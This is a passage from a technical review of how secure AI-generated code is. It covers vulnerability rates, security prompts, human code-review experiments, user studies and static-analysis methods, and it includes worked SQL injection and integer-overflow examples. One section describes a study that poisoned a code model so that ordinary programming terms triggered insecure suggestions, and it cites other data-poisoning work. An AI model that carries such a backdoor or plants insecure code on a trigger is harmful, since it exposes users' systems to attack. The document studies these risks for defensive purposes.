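The same model can have a high failure rate in Veracode's tests and a much lower rate of flawed pull requests, because every test task gives it a chance to write a particular flaw and most pull requests don't. Suppose one pull request in ten (an invented figure) involves a choice like those in the tests, and the agent gets it wrong 38% of the time, the failure rate for October 2026. Then 3.8% of pull requests would contain such a flaw.

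Many test prompts ask for code that is prone to a particular flaw but don't mention the flaw. Morkonda and colleagues took theirs from LLMSecEval, a public collection built around common weaknesses. One describes a function that receives an uploaded image and stores it in a database, without mentioning a check that the file is an image (CWE-434). Surikov gave 26 prompts from the same collection to four Claude models. Two scanners found no flaws in 54% of the first drafts from Opus 4.8 and 35% of those from Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 passed 66% of Veracode's tasks, so the same model can look mostly secure or mostly insecure depending on the tasks and the scanner.

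Code that matches an insecure pattern or triggers a scanner warning is not necessarily exploitable. Some findings are harmless in context, and many real flaws match no pattern, so a vulnerability rate based on patterns can be higher or lower than the true rate.

The studies also sample code at different stages. Veracode scans a model's first output. By the time an agent's code reaches a pull request, the agent may have tested and corrected it, and a person may have discarded worse attempts. People also decide which jobs to give an agent, and may keep the delicate ones for themselves. Published vulnerabilities include only flaws that someone found, reported and catalogued, which happens more often in popular programs than in a company's internal tools.

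Veracode's tests include no human programmers, so a failure rate of 38% can't show that models write worse code than people do. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, review the studies that compare code written with and without AI and find that they contradict one another. In one controlled trial, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code, but in another the assistant did not make code less secure. The comparisons of finished code have design problems. One, with over 500,000 samples, gave models a function's name and description taken from the finished human version, so the models had a different task from the human programmers. Another used the same 72 tasks for models and humans, but one person wrote all the human code.

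### Estimating a base rate for one code base

These figures don't transfer directly to a particular company, because each company has its own mix of tasks, models and prompts. A company can get a better estimate by closely examining a random sample of its own AI-written changes, taken before review. It helps to first separate changes that handle outside input, logins, permissions or money from the rest, since they have more opportunities for a flaw. If 10 out of 200 sampled changes are vulnerable, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%.

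Close examination is expensive, so teams often count a scanner's reports instead. They then have to correct for the scanner's mistakes. Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of vulnerable changes that the scanner flags, and *a* the share of sound changes that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall, *f*, is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

*f* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

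Solving for the base rate gives:

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose the scanner flags 12% of changes, catches 60% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The base rate is then 0.07 / 0.55, or about 13%. If the scanner wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones instead, the base rate falls by about two thirds, to 0.02 / 0.50, or 4%. To measure how often the scanner catches vulnerable changes and wrongly flags sound ones, someone has to examine a sample of changes by hand, including some that the scanner did not flag.

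### Insecure examples and the wrong rewards

The most common explanation for insecure generated code is that models learn from public code that is itself insecure. Veracode argues that they repeat what they see most often, such as database queries made by joining strings. The company also suspects that old Java code explains why models pass only 31% of its Java tasks, against 57% to 64% in the other three languages. It has not tested either idea, and its own results count against a simple version of the first. Joining strings to make queries is the textbook cause of SQL injection, yet models avoid SQL injection 84% of the time. The training data also contain many warnings about SQL injection, which may matter as much as the bad examples.

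Better evidence comes from experiments that deliberately tamper with training data. Morkonda and colleagues cite work by Cotroneo and others in which even a small amount of poisoned data made a model significantly more likely to write vulnerable code. Insecure training examples can therefore cause vulnerable output, but how much they contribute to the usual rate of vulnerable code is unknown.

Veracode also blames the way companies train models. Developers can easily reward code that compiles and passes tests, while security is harder to score. Veracode's figures fit this explanation. Since 2023, the share of generated code with correct syntax has climbed from about 50% to over 95%, while the share that passed the company's security tests stayed between 45% and 55% until this year. But these trends don't show how much of the gap is due to rewards and how much to training data. Veracode did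 not test this directly by training the same model twice, once with rewards only for working code and once with rewards for security as well.

Models that reason at length before answering have a small advantage. In July 2026 they averaged 56% on Veracode's tasks, against 51% for other models. Veracode suggests that the reasoning works as an internal code review. If so, models can detect some security flaws that they would otherwise leave in their code. But the two groups probably also differ in other ways, such as age and cost, which could explain some of the gap.

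Another of the company's explanations has changed along with its results. In spring 2026 it grouped cross-site scripting with log injection, as flaws that models fail to prevent because they can't follow data through a program. It classed cross-site scripting as a matter of recognizing patterns only after the October improvement. Because the company changed the grouping to fit the new score, the explanation does little to help predict the next one.

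### Repeated rounds of revision

People usually ask a model to revise its first answer by making the code faster, adding a feature or tidying up, and each revision can remove a security check. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure code samples in C and Java. For each of four kinds of request, they had GPT-4o revise every sample ten times in a row without human intervention, which produced 400 versions. They then checked for vulnerabilities with scanners and by hand.

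The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to "improve" the code to 67 and requests for better security to 38. In one case, when asked to speed up a function that reserves memory, the model removed the bounds checks in the first round. By the seventh, it had written its own memory manager, which used memory after releasing it. Even requests for better security introduced flaws, because the model replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions.

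The experiment exaggerates the danger in some respects. The code was secure at the start, so the number of flaws could only go up, and the versions grew more complex, which makes flaws more likely. GPT-4o is also an old model now. But the removed bounds checks are a clear example of how a model can introduce flaws. A programmer who wrote a check would probably remember why it was there, while a model that receives only the code and a request for speed may remove it to save time.

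Revision works better when the model is told which flaws to fix. Surikov had a second model list the flaws in code written by each of the four Claude models, then asked each model to repair its own code. Scanner findings fell by 42% on average, and by 57% when the list also included the scanners' findings. The same scanners judged the repairs, so the second figure partly measures how well a model can clear findings it has just been shown. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs, depending on the model and the kind of list, introduced a type of finding that wasn't there before. Repaired code therefore needs to go through all the checks again, not just the one it failed.

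### What security instructions change

Most requests to a coding agent leave out security, so the simplest remedy is to mention it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested this on whole applications. Two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, each built 100 small and medium-sized web applications twice. The two prompts for each application differed only by one added paragraph, which told the agent to follow the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most serious web application risks, and named specific measures such as safe database queries, strong password hashing and secure cookies. The same set of scanners then examined all 400 applications.

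The added paragraph cut the number of findings by about a third. The average per application fell from 20.2 to 13.2 for Claude Code and from 20.0 to 13.8 for Codex. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of them, and just over half of all findings came from a scan that only observes the running website. Much of the improvement came from better settings, such as security headers and cookie options.

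The agents also installed more outside packages under the security prompt. An average application declared about three packages under the plain prompt and more than six under the security prompt, and serious advisories about packages rose from 198 to 344. The number of advisories per package did not rise, so the increase came from the number of packages rather than their quality. Some of the added packages had no purpose. Among 38 pairs of JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 17 included a login or session package under the plain prompt, and 36 did under the security prompt. The agents apparently treated "configure secure session cookies" as a request to add sessions.

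Three packages (`connect-sqlite3`, `bcrypt` and `sqlite3`) accounted for all the serious advisories from newly added packages. The flaws were in tools that these packages use during installation. Twelve applications used only substitutes that don't need those tools, such as `bcryptjs` and `better-sqlite3`, and had no serious advisories. The 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1 each. This comparison suggests that a prompt should name the package as well as the protection, though Andročec made it after seeing the data and the group of twelve is small.

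Other studies disagree about how much security prompts help. Andročec cites a study by Kharma and colleagues, covering five models and four languages, in which prompts changed the kinds of flaw but did not significantly reduce the number of flaws. In BaxBench, a test of back-end programs, a general security reminder helped only reasoning models. In SusVibes, where agents add features to existing projects, hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem. Surikov cites a 94.5% reduction for prompts that combine general security rules with advice on the specific weakness in the task, but writing that advice requires knowing beforehand which weakness to expect.

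Andročec explains the disagreement by saying that a general paragraph works best when an agent starts from nothing and chooses all the settings itself. In an existing project, other people have already made those choices, and the agent mostly edits the program's logic. The paragraph in the experiment did include a rule about logic, that users may act only on their own resources. The invoice function breaks this rule. It is unknown whether the agents followed it, because none of the scans logged in as one customer and requested another's data.

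## Reading the change: what people catch and miss

A person who reads the invoice function could notice that nothing compares the invoice's owner with the customer asking for it. Whether people notice a flaw depends heavily on what kind it is. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most of them software professionals, about 140 lines of Java to review. The code managed employees' holidays and contained one vulnerability. For 80 participants, it was an SQL injection, because the code pasted an employee number into a database query. The other 66 got a version that never checked whether a quantity was negative, so a user could gain by entering a negative number, like the sender who transfers −500. The researchers said that they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security.

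In the first review, 52 of the 80 (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the negative quantity. The first share is about three times the second. The paper describes reviewers as seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The researchers then told reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 the negative quantity, leaving 15 who never found the first flaw and 45 who never found the second.

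Both flaws arise because the code trusts a value from outside, and both need a similar repair. But security textbooks routinely cover SQL injection, and most reviewers who found it said they had recognized it or had met it before. Those who found the negative quantity mostly credited a habit of checking inputs. It seems that many reviewers can recognize an attack they know, while far fewer can work one out from the code. However, the experiment compared only one pair of flaws, and SQL injection is also easier to see, since the code shows a query being built by joining strings but nothing marks where a lower limit is missing.

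Each version of the change also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 participants found. Finding it made no measurable difference to whether a participant found the vulnerability. However, in eight of the explanations for missing the negative quantity, reviewers said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

In the study's statistical model, reviewing code frequently and thinking about vulnerabilities while coding predicted success, but years of professional experience and security courses did not. The gain after the warning is harder to interpret because nobody reviewed the code a second time without a warning. Some people may have found the flaw only because they read the code twice.

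### What an instruction adds

A second experiment avoided that problem by randomly assigning people different instructions. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. When a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password (CWE-209). It also hashed passwords with MD5, an old and very fast function that specialists consider broken (CWE-327).

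One group received no instruction about security. The other three were told to look for security problems and read a short definition of a vulnerability, and two of them also had to work through a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 items from a code review guide by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. The shorter one had only the seven that applied to this change, including those that pointed to the two flaws.

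| What reviewers received | Found the logged password | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference and takes almost no effort to give. Still, more than half of the reviewers who received it missed that the program was writing passwords to a log.

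The checklists added no measurable benefit. The groups were so small that the seven-item list could have raised detection of the weak hash by 20 percentage points or more without the experiment confirming it. But detection of the logged password showed no sign of improvement, even though the short list pointed almost directly to it.

Participants' comments suggest some reasons. One person reached the item on hashing, considered MD5, and judged it a good choice. A checklist can direct reviewers to the right line, but they still need to know the answer to its question. An item that named the acceptable functions would require less knowledge, though the experiment didn't test that. A few people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. For others it worked as intended. One reviewer, for example, had overlooked what went into the log until they read a checklist item and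 looked again. The questions for the seven groups of flaws are also a checklist, so this result is a reason not to expect too much of them.

People who spent longer on the review found the logged password more often, and people who reported longer interruptions found it less often. This may mean that time helps, or only that careful people take longer.

Both experiments took place online, with unfamiliar code and nothing at stake. A reviewer at work knows the program better and may be held responsible for a mistake, but also has other things to do, so the percentages could be higher or lower on a real team. The effect of the instruction is more likely to carry over to real teams, because the groups differed only in what the researchers gave them.

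### Accepting code from an assistant

The researchers wrote the code in both of those experiments. Studies of AI-written code have mostly observed programmers deciding which of an AI assistant's suggestions to keep. This differs from reviewing a finished pull request, but both require a person to judge whether code they didn't write is safe.

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) poisoned a small model by training it to suggest insecure code whenever a request contained certain ordinary programming terms, and built it into a popular code editor. Thirty professional programmers, 12 of them security specialists, completed three short tasks in Python: encrypting social security numbers, fetching student records from a database, and looking up the address of a website with a system command. Ten had an assistant that wrote code from a description, ten had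 one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no assistant. None of the participants knew that the model was poisoned. The table shows how many people in each group wrote insecure code. One person without an assistant did not finish the encryption task.

| Flaw | Assistant writes code | Assistant completes lines | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
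| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command injection | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The group whose assistant wrote whole pieces of code had 40 opportunities to reject a bad suggestion, and 33 times it ended up in their solution. Most described the task in a few words, skimmed the result and checked that it ran. Four said afterwards that they weren't confident they understood their code. The security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight who had an assistant used a secure encryption key, although most knew about the general problem. They said they were short of time and concentrated on getting the program to work.

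The people without an assistant were not reading more carefully, however. They searched the web, and four of them found the same page, whose example happened to use a random key and a secure encryption mode. In the system command task, eight used a Python function that is safe unless the programmer turns on an extra option, and they left it off without thinking about it. But in the database task, nine of the ten wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, even without a poisoned model.

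No group had an ordinary, unpoisoned assistant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of using any assistant. It does show that skilled people rarely reject insecure code that works. The assistant also replaced official documentation with good examples, which may explain why it did harm in the encryption task but made no difference in the database task.

One participant noticed the danger in the system command and added a defence, and Oh and colleagues counted the result as secure. The code in their paper rejects a website name that contains either of two special characters, but still passes other names to the system's command interpreter. It allows semicolons, which also let a second command follow the first. Reviewers should check what a filter like this lets through. The better fix is to avoid the interpreter by passing the command and the name as separate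 items in a list.

### Where the studies show an effect of AI

An experiment with an ordinary assistant found no clear effect on security. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional programmers through a freelancing site. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to have a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without the password. The participants knew that the researchers would judge whether their code was secure as well as whether it worked.

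Copilot helped people write code that worked. In the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 people succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot.

Because everyone failed, the test can't show which group did worse, and the counts of individual mistakes differ only slightly. In the connection task, 18 people with Copilot and 19 without it chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify one. Counting an unspecified version as a mistake was strict, since current releases of Java refuse the outdated versions by default and such a program may be safe. A more serious omission was that none of the 44 connection programs checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, which would let an attacker with a valid certificate for another site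 intercept the traffic.

After each task, participants rated whether they had solved it securely. They said they had not in only 11 of the 88 ratings. Three of those came from people who had just used Copilot and eight from people who had worked alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overconfidence was common in both conditions, so this study gives little reason to attribute it to AI.

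Only two participants clearly raised security with Copilot on their own initiative. One asked it to review a finished program, received advice on protecting stored access tokens, and ended the task without acting on the advice. The other told Copilot that it was a security expert. Copilot's first draft accepted any certificate, but it removed that mistake when the participant asked it to double-check.

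Three earlier user studies, as Mousavi and colleagues summarize them, reached different conclusions about how AI assistants affect code security. Perry and others gave 47 students and professionals five security tasks in three languages. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overrate its security. Sandoval and others had 58 students write a data structure in C and found that the same model increased serious security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and others, with only 25 participants, found that Copilot improved security on a complex problem but made no significant difference on a simpler one.

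These results don't show that AI assistance generally makes people's code less secure. The effect probably depends on the task and on what people would have written or copied without it. The assistants in all these studies also ran on models that are now old, so the flaw rates may no longer apply. The habit of checking whether code works but not whether it is secure is less likely to have changed.

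In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional programmers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a task of their choice. The paper reports in most places that all 14 left security out of their first request, though one passage gives the number as 12. Several had described relevant vulnerabilities in the interview minutes earlier.

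Two of the 14 participants noticed security problems not mentioned in the task. One was building a function that lets users update their profiles. She saw that the assistant's code took the user's ID number from the request, so anyone could enter another person's number and change that person's profile. This is the same flaw as in the invoice example, but more harmful because an attacker can alter records as well as read them. She had about two years' experience, while more senior participants missed critical problems. The other participant asked the assistant, after the main work was done, whether any security concerns remained. It identified a risk of denial-of-service attacks, which overload a program with requests, and he admitted he hadn't thought of it.

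The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that the assistant caused the other 12 to overlook anything. One participant also said he was satisfied with the result for research purposes but wouldn't be satisfied with it at work.

Bappy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Serafini and others in which security prompts and warning messages made programmers less likely to use insecure suggestions from ChatGPT. That fits the finding that an instruction helps reviewers, and it suggests that a reminder can also work earlier, while people are deciding whether to accept code.

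### Changes that nobody reviews

Code in real projects, unlike code in experiments, isn't guaranteed a reader. In Kraishan's records, people had reviewed about half of Copilot's pull requests and very few of Codex's. The rest could include some that only another AI agent reviewed and some that nobody reviewed. People may also have read some without leaving a record, since the owner of a small project can look through a change and merge it without writing a formal review.

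The chance that review catches a flaw is the chance that someone reads the change multiplied by the chance that the reader notices the flaw. If half of all changes get a human reader, and readers find a flaw like the negative quantity 21% of the time, as in the first review of 2021, reading catches about one such flaw in ten. The figure would be much higher if every change got a reader who had been asked to look for security problems, but the experiments don't give a number for that combination of flaw and instruction.

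A team that wants to know its review coverage should count human and model reviews separately, because a pull request with a dozen comments may not have had a human reader.

### Why people miss flaws

The best-supported explanation for missed flaws is that people read code to see whether it works. The 2022 experiment varied only what reviewers received, and the security instruction alone raised detection of the weak hash from 21% to 61%, so many reviewers already had the knowledge but weren't using it. Oh and colleagues found the same priority when they surveyed 238 programmers and students. When asked why they trusted or distrusted an assistant's code, people mostly talked about whether it was correct, and only three mentioned security.

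Even after a warning, 45 of the 66 people reviewing the code with the negative-quantity flaw failed to find it, so attention doesn't explain everything. They had no familiar attack to look for and no faulty line to find, because the flaw was a missing check.

Omissions are especially hard to see when a library supplies the missing behaviour. In the connection task, only three of the 44 programs accepted every certificate, but all 44 failed to check the server's name. Java's standard tools check by default that a certificate comes from a trusted issuer, but leave the name check to the programmer. For both checks, most people got the library's default behaviour. This also explains the safe results in the system command task. These findings are about people writing code, but reviewers face the same difficulty because default settings don't appear in the code they read.

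The length of a change probably matters too, though none of these experiments varied it. The changes Braz and her co-authors used were 137 to 160 lines long, and Claude Code's typical pull request in Kraishan's data was more than three times that length. A reviewer with half an hour for each would have to read the pull request more than three times as fast.

The evidence on trust in fluent, confident code is mixed. Participants in the study by Bappy and colleagues mostly rated their trust in AI code between 4 and 7 out of 10, and some compared the assistant to a junior colleague whose work needs checking. Despite their stated doubts, most accepted code without checking its security. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of AI may therefore achieve little unless they also know what to check.

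### A reading procedure

The following steps are meant to counter those causes. Only the first has been tested in a controlled experiment on code review.

1. Ask the reviewer explicitly to look for security problems. The 2022 experiment supports this strongly. It is also reasonable to make this a separate reading, after checking that the feature works, but neither experiment compared one reading with two.

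2. Before opening the code, write down what nobody should be able to do, starting from the request and from what the data are. A missing check only shows up when a reader compares the code with a rule. This step is untested.

3. List every value that someone outside the program can choose, and consider awkward ones: zero, a negative number, a very large number, another customer's number, text with a line break. People who found the negative quantity in 2021 often credited a habit of this kind. That is weak evidence, because they gave their reasons after the researchers had shown them the answer.

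4. For each rule, find the line that enforces it. Check that the line runs before the action it protects, and that it doesn't rely on a value the caller can choose. If the check might be in another file, open that file, even if the pull request doesn't change it. This is untested, but it turns a missing check into something a reader can look for.

5. Look up what each security-related library call does by default, in the official documentation for the version in use. The results on certificates and system commands make this sensible, but nobody in those studies tested it as a review method.

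6. Keep reading after finding a problem. The people who mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability show why, though no experiment has measured whether the advice helps.

This full reading takes time, so it makes sense to reserve it for riskier changes, such as those affecting logins or payments. If a pull request is too long to read properly, the reviewer can ask the agent to split it into smaller ones. Both suggestions are also untested.

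These steps form a checklist, and in the 2022 experiment checklists added no measurable benefit. Participants in that experiment could answer each item with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", while these steps require a written rule, a list of values and a line number. It is harder to give a line number than to answer "yes" without looking at the code. Whether this improves detection is unknown. A team could test it on old changes with known flaws by giving some reviewers the whole procedure and others only the instruction.

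### The invoice function, step by step

The request in the invoice example was "let customers open an invoice by its number". A reviewer asked to look for security problems might start with the rules that nobody should be able to open an invoice without logging in and that no customer should be able to open another customer's invoice. The request contains neither rule, so the reviewer has to supply them from general knowledge of invoices. There may be legitimate exceptions, such as an accountant who handles several customers, which the person who made the request can settle.

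The login session and the invoice number in the web address both come from outside the program. The server issues the session, so Ana can't just claim to be Ben, but she can enter any invoice number. The route uses `<int:invoice_id>`, which in Flask, the Python web framework used here, rejects text and negative numbers. The remaining cases of interest are a number that doesn't exist and the number of somebody else's invoice.

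The reviewer then looks for the line that enforces each rule. `@login_required` enforces the first. Only two other lines could enforce the second. `Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)` looks up the invoice by number alone, and `jsonify(invoice.to_dict())` only turns the result into a response. Neither refers to an owner or the current user.

This is probably a flaw, but the reviewer should open the file that defines `Invoice` before reporting it. Some programs have central code that restricts every database query to the current user's records. If this program does, Ana's request for invoice 1042 finds nothing and the report would be a false alarm.

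The same file contains `to_dict`, which determines what information leaves the server. Suppose it returns every column in the database, including a private note about whether the customer pays on time. Customers would then see that note even on their own invoices. A reviewer who stopped at the missing ownership check would miss this, and the pull request doesn't show it because the agent only called an existing function.

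A useful report describes a request that anyone can repeat: "Log in as Ana and open `/invoices/1042`, which belongs to Ben. The page returns his invoice but should return 'not found'." This is more persuasive than a general remark about access control, and a developer can turn it into a test. The reviewer should also look for other functions that fetch invoices by number, such as one that produces a PDF, since they may lack the same check.

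When the agent submits a repair, the reviewer has to read that too. The correct version compares the invoice's owner with `current_user.id`, which comes from the login session. This one looks much the same:

```python
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(id=invoice_id, owner_id=request.args["owner_id"]).first_or_404()
```

The code does compare owners, and a test in which Ana opens her own invoice will pass. But `request.args` holds values from the web address, so Ana can enter Ben's customer number as easily as his invoice number. The programmer in the profile task caught the same mistake when she asked where the user's identity came from.

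## Scanning the code without running it

A static analysis tool, or scanner, can apply the same rules to every change, including pull requests that no person reads. Some scanners only match text known to be dangerous. Others follow data from one part of a program to another, and a few calculate whether any input could make a particular line fail. These last two methods can find flaws that text matching misses, but they take longer and depend on more assumptions. Many commercial scanners combine several methods.

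### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes a piece of dangerous code, and the scanner reports every match. Early tools such as FlawFinder worked mainly this way, according to *Memoir* (2026), a paper on reducing scanners' false alarms. Newer tools usually parse the code before matching, so they recognize a call to `eval` that spans two lines and ignore the word `eval` in a comment.

Pattern rules work well for unsafe choices that show up in a single call, such as hashing passwords with MD5 or using the unrestricted YAML reader that Kimi-K3 picked. They are fast, and anyone can read a rule and see what it covers. But they match code without regard to its purpose. A rule against Python's `random` module flags both the predictable password-reset token and a program that shuffles a playlist.

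Small changes in layout can also cause a pattern to miss a flaw. A rule that looks for joined strings inside a database call misses a query assembled one line earlier. To catch it, the scanner has to track the query from the line where it is assembled to the call that uses it.

### Following untrusted input

Taint analysis marks data that comes from outside the program and tracks where it goes. The places where such data enters are called sources, and the operations where it can do harm are called sinks. This code lets staff search for a customer by name:

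```python
@app.get("/customers")
@login_required
def find_customers():
    name = request.args["name"]
    wanted = name.strip()
    query = build_query(wanted)
    return jsonify(db.execute(query).fetchall())

def build_query(text):
    return "SELECT id, name FROM customers WHERE name = '" + text + "'"
```

`request.args` is on the scanner's list of sources because it holds values from the web address, so the scanner marks `name` as tainted. `strip` only removes spaces at the ends, so `wanted` is tainted too. The scanner follows `wanted` into `build_query`, where it becomes `text`, and marks the joined string that the function returns. `find_customers` stores that string in `query` and passes it to `db.execute`. The scanner's list of sinks includes the text of a database command, so the scanner reports SQL injection (CWE-89) and shows the path from `request.args` to `db.execute`. Someone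 who enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name gets every customer, because the condition is then always true.

The repair sends the name separately from the command:

```python
rows = db.execute("SELECT id, name FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (wanted,))
```

`wanted` is still tainted, but the database now receives it as a value to compare and never reads it as part of the command. A well-written rule treats only the command text as a sink, so it reports nothing here. A cruder rule reports any outside input near a database query, and *QASecClaw* (2026) gives this as a typical false alarm. The paper explains that most scanners tend to report too much because their makers would rather raise a false alarm than miss a vulnerability.

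Some steps remove the taint. If the program converts the input to a whole number, the input can no longer contain SQL, so the scanner stops marking it as tainted. These cleaning steps only work for particular sinks. A scanner that accepts `html.escape` for every sink will miss the log injection in `record_failure`, because `html.escape` doesn't remove line breaks.

The result depends on three lists (sources, sinks and cleaning steps), and the lists that come with a scanner cover only popular libraries. If a company's programmers send all their queries through an internal function called `run_report`, and the scanner can't analyze the code inside it, the scanner stops tracing the data there and reports nothing. If they have written their own function to validate input, it isn't on the list of cleaning steps, so the scanner raises a false alarm. The scanner may also lose track of data that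 the program stores in a database and reads back later, and some tools stop following data at the edge of a function or file.

### Calculating with a solver

A memory overflow can depend on a number rather than on where data comes from. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical or arithmetic condition can be met and, if so, gives values that meet it. This C code reserves memory for a list of numbers and then fills it:

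```c
int *items = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = read_number();
```

An `int` takes up 4 bytes on nearly all current systems, so the program asks for 4 × *n* bytes. On a 32-bit system, a size can be at most 4,294,967,295, and anything larger wraps round and starts again from 0. To find out whether that can happen here, an analyst gives the solver two conditions:

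0 ≤ *n* ≤ 4,294,967,295

4 × *n* ≥ 4,294,967,296

One solution is *n* = 1,073,741,825. That many numbers need 4,294,967,300 bytes, which is 4 more than 4,294,967,296, so the size wraps to 4. The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one number, but the loop tries to write more than a billion. The second number lands outside the reserved memory. The program will probably crash long before the loop ends, but by then it will have overwritten whatever was next to the list.

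The solver uses the conditions to rule out large groups of values at once, so it doesn't have to try four billion counts one by one. If the function started with `if (n > 1000) return NULL;`, the solver would get a third condition, *n* ≤ 1000, and the program would never request more than 4,000 bytes. The solver would then report that no value meets all three conditions. That result covers every possible count, provided the conditions describe the program correctly.

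Where no natural limit exists, the usual repair is to test the count before multiplying:

```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int))
    return NULL;
```

`SIZE_MAX` is the largest possible size. The test divides instead of multiplying, so its own arithmetic can't wrap around. On a 32-bit system, it rejects any count above 1,073,741,823.

### The claims in *Broken by Default*

Blain and Noiseux (2026) argue in *Broken by Default* that solvers find flaws other scanners can't. They gave 500 prompts to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 3,500 programs. The prompts covered memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling, with 100 for each. Their tool, COBALT, searches the code for suspicious patterns, such as a memory allocation without an overflow check. When it can, it then turns the suspected failure into a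 condition for Z3, a widely used SMT solver.

COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. Z3 produced a failing value for 1,055 of the flagged programs, a little over half, and the rest were flagged only because they matched a pattern.

Blain and Noiseux also tested a smaller set of 250 programs, which five models had written from 50 prompts. COBALT flagged 162 of these, and Z3 confirmed 90. Six common tools (Semgrep, Bandit, Cppcheck, Clang Static Analyzer, FlawFinder and CodeQL) together caught 2 of the 90, and those only because Semgrep flagged `strcat`, a risky text function in the same code, rather than the overflow. CodeQL caught none. Adding security instructions to the prompts reduced the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, with hardly any change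 for memory allocation.

The researchers also asked the models to review their own programs that a solver had confirmed were vulnerable. The models recognized 70 of 89 as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Models often seem to write weaknesses that they can recognize. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89.

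The comparison with the six tools has a similar gap. COBALT selected the 90 programs, so they could not include a flaw that CodeQL finds and COBALT misses. The result of 2 in 90 measures how often the other tools agree with COBALT. The study also has no known-safe programs, so it can't show how often COBALT raises false alarms. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which gives them an interest in the outcome.

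The word "proven" is a bigger problem. For an allocation like the one above, the paper describes the condition as a product smaller than *n*, where *n* is a 32-bit count that can take any value. Some value of *n* meets this condition whenever the items are larger than one byte, so Z3 will return "yes" for every such line, whatever the rest of the program does. The calculation is correct, but all the information about the particular program comes from the pattern search that selected the line.

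That matters because the rest of the program can make the failure impossible. On a 64-bit system, which includes nearly every current server and laptop, the size can go up to about 18 billion billion. If *n* is a 32-bit number, 4,294,967,300 fits and nothing wraps. The program requests about 4 gigabytes, which could still exhaust the machine's memory. The size can wrap on such a system if *n* is a 64-bit number and reaches about 4.6 billion billion, or if the programmer first stores the product in a 32-bit variable. Another function may also limit the count before calling this one.

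This helps explain why CodeQL found nothing. As Blain and Noiseux note, its overflow queries look for a path from untrusted input to the calculation. A function written for a test prompt often has no caller, so there may be no such path. A single pattern rule that flags every `malloc` with an unchecked multiplication would find the lines CodeQL missed, although Blain and Noiseux call the gap structural. The makers of general-purpose scanners have good reason to leave that rule out because it would flag code in most C programs, including many where the count can never exceed a few hundred.

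The researchers ran seven of the flagged programs, and six failed as predicted. According to the abstract, AddressSanitizer, a runtime memory checker, confirmed all six failures, but the detailed results list only four memory faults, one of which was a request for more memory than the checker allows. The other two failures were a cracked password hash and an SQL injection. The researchers fed the failing values in directly, so the tests don't show that an outsider could supply them. It is also unclear what Z3 proved about the 22 Python programs among the 90, because the only formula in the paper is for integer overflow, and Python's ordinary integers don't overflow.

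Even so, the models in the study often left out the overflow check, and common scanners rarely reported the omission. A clean scan is therefore not evidence that memory sizes in C code are safe, especially on small devices that still use 32-bit sizes.

### Bounded model checking

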